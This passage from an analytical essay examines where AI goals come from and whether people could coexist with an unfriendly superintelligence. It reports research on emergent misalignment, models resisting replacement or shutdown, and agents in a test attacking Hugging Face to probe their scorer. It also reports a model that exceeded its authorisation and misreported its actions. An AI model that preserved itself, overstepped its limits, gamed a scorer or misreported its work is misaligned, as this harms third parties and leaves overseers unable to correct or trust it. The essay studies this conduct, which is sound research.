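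NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei's essay raised the worry that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors. He cited an episode in which a group of AI agents had gone beyond their assigned task and attacked unrelated targets. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek agreements with other countries, particularly China. He thought slowing down would be worthwhile only if companies used the time to improve their operations, testing, alignment work and methods for seeing what happens inside a model.

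Calls to slow AI development have proved hard to follow. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

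Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei, the CEO, still considered a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

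Amodei wanted a law to go further than Anthropic had. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would apply only to companies building the most advanced models. They would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and let evaluators work inside the company. Regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. Amodei preferred stopping models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, rather than limiting computing power, but he proposed no specific thresholds.

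OpenAI answered within hours. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. A longer Chinese version, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, adds that a company would have to prove it could handle the risks of each level before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what the model was doing.

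OpenAI suggested measuring a model's level by its perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't show what a model would do with its abilities. OpenAI didn't specify what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

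Some people rejected slowing down altogether. UA.News reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei and Altman, and that President Trump was sceptical. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people into accepting rules that would protect it from competitors. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. AI companies, however, might gain from a slowdown because each new generation of models costs more to build. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

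Other critics thought the proposed slowdown was far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In an earlier post, he had described Amodei's September proposal as slowing to about 50, and had insisted that the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

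Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI is improving itself. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add 84 days, not quite enough for one extra review in the earlier example. Six of the waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days, enough for roughly four to six extra reviews. If each review had a 30 percent chance of finding a flawed goal, the chance that all of them missed it would be 12 to 24 percent. On these numbers, Häggström's complaint about the voluntary wait is fair, but the legally required wait could do some good.

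Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check the six-week delay, because outsiders never saw the original training date and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. However, the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October document for investors, where a false statement would carry legal risks. The 14-day rule is hard to check for the same reason, since the company decides which research counts as capabilities and which counts as safety. Embedded evaluators might help if they had enough access and could publish what they found.

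According to Lotz, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are so close together. He may be right about how far it would set Anthropic back, but that doesn't show how much safer it would make anyone. Slowing down helps if developers can tell what a system is pursuing before it becomes too powerful to correct.

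## Where the goals of today's systems come from

In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined a young AI that gave no special importance to itself, so when someone pointed at it, it turned around to see what was behind it. Today's systems start from almost the opposite position. Before developers train a chatbot to be helpful, it has learned from more accounts of jealousy, loyalty, revenge and fear of death than a person could read in a lifetime. The developers then train it to behave like a particular character and reward it for finishing tasks. Each stage could give it motives, and these may conflict.

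### Three stages of training

The first stage, pre-training, teaches a system to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Suppose the text is a letter from a man who has just found out that his business partner cheated him. To predict the next sentence well, the system has to learn how angry people behave, whether or not anything inside it resembles anger.

Yudkowsky didn't expect selfishness, spite or pity, which evolved in humans, to appear in a program by chance. But a system that learns from human writing can acquire these motives by copying the many examples in it. The writing also includes stories about machines that rebel, and a system may draw on these when working out how an AI would behave.

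Learning how a vengeful man behaves is different from wanting revenge. A crime novelist can write a convincing murderer without harming anyone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The forum version compares the language model to an actor or author, and the chatbot to one of the characters it can play. Some of these characters are based on real people, and others come from fiction.

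Today's systems still show traces of the people whose writing they learned from. *The persona selection model*, a short summary from Anthropic, describes how Claude, the company's chatbot, once told staff that it would bring them snacks and would be wearing a blazer and tie. There is no obvious reason to train a chatbot to say this, but a person offering to bring snacks might well mention what they would be wearing.

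In the second stage, developers train the model towards the character they want, usually a helpful, honest and polite one. They show it examples of good answers, or have people or other AI models judge its answers, and adjust it to make the preferred kind more likely. This could make the model really care about users, but it could also make it want approval, because the training can reward only what looks good to whoever is judging. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls the company's own efforts to shape a model's character "more of an art than a science". It also mentions that xAI's chatbot Grok, for a brief period, sometimes called itself "MechaHitler".

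The third stage rewards the model for completing tasks, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Suppose 30 percent of the tasks are impossible to do honestly, and cheating on those goes undetected half the time. An agent that never cheats solves 70 percent of the tasks, while one that cheats only on the impossible ones appears to solve 85 percent. If the reward depends only on this score, training will favour cheating. If the penalty for each detected cheat equals the reward for a solved task, the two agents receive the same total reward, so the developers have to catch more than half the cheating for the honest agent to receive more.

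This stage could make a system persistent, and perhaps make it care about the scoring itself. Yudkowsky expected something similar from directed evolution. An agent that cares only about its score needn't have any human motives, or care what happens to it after the task ends.

### What a model learned from insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training could change a model's apparent character. They took OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained it further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and argued that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

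*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. The second control suggests that insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect. The model seems to have learned to act like someone who would secretly give faulty code to a person who had asked for help.

Researchers at OpenAI then tested how general the effect was (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They produced bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. All eight copies became broadly misaligned, which in this experiment meant expressing an intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money,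 it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for giving wrong answers, without showing it examples. A reward is a single number and carries little information, so they suggest that the training activates something the model already has. The model sometimes referred to characters such as a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

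They then looked for this character inside GPT-4o, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misaligned behaviour, and they called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Ordinary retraining on 200 harmless examples was also enough to completely remove the misalignment caused by the insecure code training.

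In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where such characters come from. They trained four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and asked each one eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned. When they trained the same models on good advice in the same fields, at most one answer in 240 was misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in a model that had received only good advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62 percent.

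Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated these features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful power, which supports the idea that the bad character comes from human writing. Training the models on those documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same material did. A model apparently has to be trained on more than text about villains to become misaligned. It may have to be trained to answer as a villain, though Vetter and colleagues can't yet separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of AI-written phrasing. They also had to use a public collection of web pages as a stand-in for the models' training data, which the companies don't disclose.

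These results qualify Yudkowsky's view that a machine's unfriendliness would come from indifference. The models expressed something much more like malice, without being asked to. However, this kind of malice seems easy to prevent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on risky or harmful advice but made half of the training examples ordinary conversation. Only one model became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 percent.

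Wang and colleagues also studied a more realistic case, in which models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. This may be the more important result, because any company might reward cheating by accident, but none has a reason to train a model on bad car advice.

### Whether models have preferences of their own

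A model that gives a villainous answer might only be playing a role. To find out whether models have more settled values, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which outcome in each pair they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers repeated the questions with the options swapped in case a model favoured whichever came first.

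They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one set of scores. In their formula, each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative probability under the standard bell curve. If x scores one point more than y and each score has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. If the scores are equal, it should choose x half the time.

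The larger the model, the better the scores predicted choices that the researchers had held back. Larger models' choices were also more consistent. Random choices would form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1 percent of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also partly read the scores from the models' internal activity, so they hadn't simply imposed the rankings on the answers.

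Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. It also valued some other AIs' wellbeing above that of certain humans. The same model might deny ranking one country's people above another's if asked directly.

The figure of ten lives needs some caution. The researchers assumed that the value of N lives in a country is a ln(N) + b, where a shows how much the model responds to numbers and b is a starting level for that country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is:

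e^((difference in b) / a)

With a difference of 0.5 in b, the exchange rate is about 1.6 if a is 1 and about 12 if a is 0.2. A model whose answers depend little on the number of people involved will therefore seem to value some lives far more than others, even if its bias is small. The method also doesn't let the model decline to choose, and no one's life depends on its answers.

Mazeika and colleagues call GPT-4o selfish because it ranks its own wellbeing above an American's. If it is selfish, the trait might come from human writing, in which nearly every narrator cares about their own wellbeing, since GPT-4o didn't evolve by natural selection. But the preferences a system shows in hypothetical choices may have little influence on what it does in a real task.

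### Self-preservation and the role in the prompt

Tests of self-preservation measure behaviour more directly. In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that some models had interfered with a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), they resisted in up to 97 percent of trials, even when explicitly told not to interfere. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda objected that the models may simply have received conflicting instructions. An employee told both to finish a report and to go home when the lights go out might turn the lights back on just to finish the report.

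*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 1,000 scenarios in which a company must decide whether to replace an AI system with a better one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement. The two systems' test scores were the same both times, with the replacement ahead by up to five percentage points on average.

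Migliarini and colleagues counted a case as self-preservation only if a model recommended keeping the existing system when it was given that role, and recommended the upgrade when it was given the role of the replacement. They didn't count a model that consistently recommended the upgrade, or consistently argued that such a small gain wasn't worth the trouble. Of the 23 models they tested, 13 showed self-preservation in more than 40 percent of scenarios, with rates from 3.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of xAI's Grok 4. A model in the existing system's role would warn about switching costs and operational risks that the scenario never mentioned, then dismiss the same costs as negligible when it was the replacement.

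To test whether the models were only playing their assigned roles, which wouldn't be evidence of a survival instinct, the researchers also had each model judge the scenarios as an outsider with no stake in the decision. The models' verdicts as the replacement consistently resembled their verdicts as the outsider, but the most biased models often gave different verdicts when they played the existing system. The bias therefore appeared mainly when a model was in the role that faced removal.

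Still, the role clearly matters, because small changes to the prompt had large effects. These are the rates for two versions of Qwen3-30B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, one of which reasons at length before it answers:

| What the prompt added | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor would also give an answer | 81.4% | 38.9% |
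| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The 33.2 percent figure varied by about 15 points between runs, so some of the smaller differences in the last column may be noise. One added instruction cut the rate from 76.6 to 32.1 percent, a drop too large to be noise, but the model still held on to its post in nearly a third of cases after being ordered to give it up.

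Migliarini and colleagues present their test as a check of instrumental convergence, but the results don't fit that theory very well. A system whose goal was for the company to have the best software would step aside for a better system, because its own survival would then get in the way of that goal. The models that refused behaved more like employees afraid of losing their jobs, who are common in human writing, than like Omohundro's self-improving machines. Long reasoning also made the models less self-protective, whereas it should help a system that protected itself only as a means to a goal to recognize how survival is useful.

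If the behaviour comes from a role, it should be easier to change than a goal the system pursues in every situation. But the behaviour can still do damage. If a company let one of these models decide whether to replace itself, the company would keep the worse software whether the model feared removal or only acted as though it did. In a version of the test where the existing system was known to produce insecure or malicious code, most of the six models still defended it in over a third of scenarios.

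Even a low score isn't necessarily good news. When Migliarini and colleagues used the real names and published results of commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse results. It didn't favour itself, but perhaps only because it deferred to all the other models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI did serious harm outside the test, apparently without wanting to hurt anyone. The instructions for the test, ExploitGym, allowed only the intended way of solving each problem, but the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the problems can't be solved that way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

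OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the attack's busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the program that would score their work. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, while about 30 percent seemed mainly to want solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had got them legitimately. They hoped that Hugging Face held clues about how the scorer worked.

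The agents treated Hugging Face much as Yudkowsky's traffic controller treats pedestrians. Unlike the controller, many of them recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part, and another that blocked a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did.

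The agents weren't selfish either, at least in Yudkowsky's sense, though that didn't help Hugging Face. Many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help the others. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected AIs with shared goals to cooperate in much this way, and he was right that they would be efficient.

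The figures on motives are less certain than they look. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study an enormous amount of text, so they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify the agents' reasoning and couldn't check most of its work. About 5 percent of the attackers were copies of that same model. The other 95 percent were copies of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't question. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated one another's requests as instructions. One would expect a system rewarded for its score to take an interest in the scorer, but this explanation remains a guess because the investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

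### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model for reasons that suggest a conflict between the second and third stages of training. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it also didn't truthfully report what it had done.

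According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the new model had become better at overcoming "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. But it would carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. An assistant that can't log in to a database might give up, ask its user for access or look for another way in. Training it not to give up makes both asking and looking for another way in more likely, and only asking is reliably safe.

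GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown the same problem when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated computer networks with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of trials, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer trials. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation.

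OpenAI had similar trouble with another model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

OpenAI hasn't abandoned the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the cause, then use further training that rewards correct behaviour. Such training may well teach a model to stay within limits, since testers can check a computer log to see which tools it used. It is riskier for honesty, because if testers catch only some false reports, the training also rewards the ones they miss.

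### Goals nobody chose, or a character that developers can shape

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that developers grow an AI more than they design it. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and the system acquires whatever drives happen to produce those outputs. These drives may match the developers' intentions only under training conditions. Natural selection, for example, gave people a taste for sweet foods because these supplied energy, but people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and supplies almost none. An AI trained to please its users might likewise come to want something that merely resembled pleased users, and it would pursue that once it had the power to.

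Others think developers can train an AI to have a good character. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company is aiming for. It mostly gives reasons rather than rules, but it absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and to care about the people it deals with and the wider world. For now, though, it asks Claude to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight, because training might have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing. An AI that resisted being switched off in order to protect people, as a mother might for her toddler, would violate that priority.

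Anthropic has also tried to reduce bad behaviour more directly. In August 2026 it reported a study in which AI systems acting as researchers reduced ten alignment failures. This is encouraging, because such work could keep pace with faster AI development. But a researcher, human or automated, can reduce a failure only after finding some way to measure it, and Yudkowsky and Soares most fear failures that no measurement reveals before it is too late.

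Both views can account for emergent misalignment. As Yudkowsky and Soares would point out, nobody chose the hostility that came from training on insecure code. But the idea that training selects a character explains more of the details. It explains why training on the same code did no harm when the code was presented as educational, why the models became recognizable villains rather than something stranger, and why a few hundred good examples restored the Assistant character. If human writing already contains a decent character, developers need to select it and keep it in place rather than specify human values from nothing.

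The attack on Hugging Face fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account better. Few characters in human writing care so much about how a scoring program works, and many of the agents carried on despite recognizing that they shouldn't. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of training, in which a system first learns a character from human writing and task rewards then gradually pull it away from that character. If so, a model that trains briefly on tasks after learning to be a decent assistant might remain one, while a model rewarded for results for far longer might keep the assistant's manner but lose its restraint.

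It is also unclear whether the Assistant is the only thing in a language model that has goals. The model might have goals separate from those of the Assistant character it plays, just as an actor who plays a saint may have plans of his own. Nobody has shown that a language model has such goals, but the Assistant's good behavior wouldn't rule them out.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of these systems was a superintelligence, but some claims about superintelligence are general enough to test on ordinary systems. One is that a machine without evolved drives would never attack anyone unless somebody had built in the wish to. The agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked the company without any such wish being built in, which counts against that claim. Another is that training always produces alien goals. If that were true, it would be hard to explain why so little retraining is needed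 to make a model that acts like a villain behave like an assistant again.

Trends across models might be a better guide to future systems, but those that Mazeika and colleagues found are mixed. More capable models were generally more opposed to outcomes that gave AI coercive power, although there were some exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences, especially strong ones, reversed in future. That resembles Gandhi's refusal of the pill, and whether it is good or bad depends on the system's values. Mazeika and colleagues stressed that current models did not appear to actively resist such changes. The models they studied date from early 2025 or before, and were far weaker than those of late 2026.

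The harm an agent does depends on its abilities as well as its motives. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and the company locked out the rest the next day. A superintelligence with the same interest in its score might be harder to stop. In the earlier 100-unit example, two goals led to the same result until the system became strong enough to take what people needed. Tests of today's systems can reveal some bad goals before that point, but they can't show that a system that has behaved well would still do so with more power.

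Tests may also become less informative as systems improve. The Qwen model that reasoned at length seemed to protect itself less when the prompt said that it was being evaluated, and a superintelligence would presumably detect a test without being told. Detecting a test could make a system look either better or worse than it is, since it may attack targets it recognizes as simulated even if it would not attack real ones. Developers would then need to determine a system's goals from its internal workings. Wang and colleagues were able to do this for one villainous character in GPT-4o, but they already knew from the model's answers that something was wrong.

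## Whether people could live well beside an unfriendly superintelligence

Even if developers miss the flaw and a superintelligence comes to power with a goal that leaves people out, disaster doesn't automatically follow. People already get along with many others who care little about them. A baker needn't love his customers to sell them good bread. He wants their money, the law punishes him if he poisons them, and he would probably prefer that they didn't starve. A superintelligence might treat people decently for similar reasons, but it would be much stronger than they are, whereas a baker is about as strong as his customers.

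### Trade between unequals

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that almost any intelligent AI would cooperate with people while they were roughly its equals, even if its goal was to build a 200-foot cheesecake. An AI that wanted to exterminate people would cooperate until it was strong enough to succeed.

This kind of alliance can end when one side no longer needs the other. Yudkowsky quoted a remark by Michael Butler, based on Robert Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, that stable cooperation requires rough parity between the players. Programmers would therefore have to build an AI that stayed friendly after it became much more powerful than humanity. They might try to make its friendliness conditional, so that it would be kind to humanity forever if humanity was kind to it while it was weak. Yudkowsky saw no reason why this would be easier than building unconditional kindness. It would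 also make everyone's future depend on how a few people had treated the AI early on.

The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to offer more hope. It shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50.

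Freedonia's lead is greater in buns, so it should make more of them. Suppose it makes all 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries end up with what they had before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some jobs for a while, perhaps those that need delicate hands. They argue that even after AIs surpass people at every job, an AI's time might be so valuable that the AI would pay people to do the less important work.

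But the wage might be too low to live on. Suppose a superintelligence can build and run a machine that does a clerk's work for 5 cents a day. It won't pay a clerk more than that, and nobody can live on 5 cents a day. Salib and Goldstein could reply that the machine would be more valuable doing other work, but this helps the clerk only if machines are scarce. If the superintelligence can always build another one for the same price, it can use machines for both the clerical work and the more valuable work. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but as Yudkowsky points out, it isn't always profitable to feed a horse enough to keep it alive.

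Ricardo's law also compares only trading with not trading, and ignores the option of taking the other side's resources. Suppose a farmer lives off her land and sells a superintelligence work worth 10 dollars a day. Solar panels covering her land could power machines that do work worth 1,000 dollars a day. The superintelligence gains by hiring her, but it gains a hundred times as much by taking the land. Yudkowsky makes this point about the European colonization of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the colonists than the inhabitants' land.

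### Contracts and property for AIs

People don't usually take their neighbours' land, partly because the law protects it. Salib and Goldstein want to bring AIs under the same law by giving them the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights, although people don't generally think corporations care about humanity.

Their argument begins with the danger under present law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. If an AI shares 40 percent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the owner will want to shut it down or retrain it. An AI that can plan will expect this and resist, and people will then try harder to stop it. Salib and Goldstein describe the resulting conflict with these payoffs:

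| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

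A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people could solve it by promising never to shut AIs down. AIs would have no reason to trust this promise as they became more powerful, and it would benefit them only at people's expense.

Small contracts are different because courts can enforce them and both sides gain. An AI might provide a vaccine in return for some computing power, then another vaccine for some more. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side. An attack could gain as much as 5,000, but it would end the trading forever, and after 1,667 deals each side would have 5,001. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the threat of a fine might deter it from fraud or violence.

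There is some evidence that trade encourages peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these cases could have replaced the other with machines.

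The model's result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein give later gains the same weight as earlier ones, and say that discounting later gains would generally just increase the number of deals required. That is true if the discount is small enough. If each deal counts 0.05 percent less than the one before, the total passes 5,000 after about 3,600 deals. If each counts 0.1 percent less, an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better.

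Contracts also leave each side with a reason to strike first if it expects an attack. Suppose a series of deals is worth 6,000 to each side. A side then does better by trading than by attacking only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the other will trade too. Contracts make peace possible, but people and AIs would still have to trust each other enough to start trading.

The model gives both sides the same payoffs, which suits an AI of roughly human power better than a superintelligence. A superintelligence might gain 5,000 by attacking even if people fought back. If people's work were worth only 0.01 per deal to it, it would need 500,000 deals to match that gain. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights won't make people any safer if they have nothing to offer. People could sell land and materials, but this would protect them only until the AIs had bought what they wanted.

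People might also be able to deter AIs from taking over. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system, like the one Russia reportedly built for its nuclear weapons, that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they took over. This would work only as long as a superintelligence couldn't disable the system, which might also go off by accident.

Even if the AIs obeyed the law, people could become poor. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people keep an absolute, or at least a comparative, advantage in producing some things. It mentioned cost disease, in which goods become relatively expensive because it is hard to produce them more efficiently. For example, a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time, so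 concerts have become more expensive relative to clothes. People might live well if AIs wanted something that only people could supply. Otherwise, they would have to live on what they already owned.

### Whether AIs would protect human property

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs would have a reason to respect human property even if people had little to sell. If the law protected AIs' property too, an AI that helped to rob people would weaken its own protection. An older AI would have particular reason to worry about losing that protection, since newer AIs might soon be as far ahead of it as it is ahead of people.

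This is plausible if the AIs can't tell where the robbery would stop. But they might find an obvious place to stop, such as the line between humans and machines. AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, discusses the British settlement of Tasmania. The settlers took the Aboriginal Tasmanians' land but went on respecting one another's property. They had no reason to think dispossessing the Tasmanians put their own farms at risk.

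The argument also requires many AIs, none of them strong enough to do without the law's protection. A single superintelligence with no rivals could rob humans without fear of being robbed next.

### A little care

If people have nothing to sell and no way to defend themselves, they have to hope that the superintelligence cares about them at least slightly. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that one that didn't care could burn living things as fuel, and that even if it took only the Sun's energy, the Earth would freeze. It would also have reason to see people as a threat, because they might build another superintelligence.

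Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should have asked how much the superintelligence would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that its resources would increase by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Sparing people would mainly delay it, since it would have to expand more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. Christiano thought the delay would be about a month. He also thought a powerful AI could guard against the threat of a second superintelligence using less than a trillionth of its resources.

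A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. If sparing people would take that small a share of a superintelligence's resources, even a faint wish to spare them should outweigh the gain from killing them.

Training might give a superintelligence some wish to be kind to humans. Christiano argued that evolution was not aimed at making humans kind to weaker species, yet humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on them. AI developers do aim for kindness, by training systems to imitate people and to behave kindly. He also expected an AI's preferences to be messy, so that at least one of them might favour the people who made it.

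Soares thought that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it became more capable, was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The AI might care about people in the wrong way. If it wanted to satisfy their preferences, it might grant all their wishes, including wishes that destroyed them. To satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. It might also prefer to make something that resembled humanity but suited its tastes better, just as people who protect nature might be tempted to remove the suffering of wild animals.

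Christiano answered that anyone who really wants to help a weaker creature will notice if it objects, and will try something else. This is a good reply if the AI cares about the people who actually exist. An AI that simply likes having people around might replace them with others it likes better. The exchange changed Soares's view slightly, and he came to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an unfriendly AI would keep people alive but warp them to suit its preferences.

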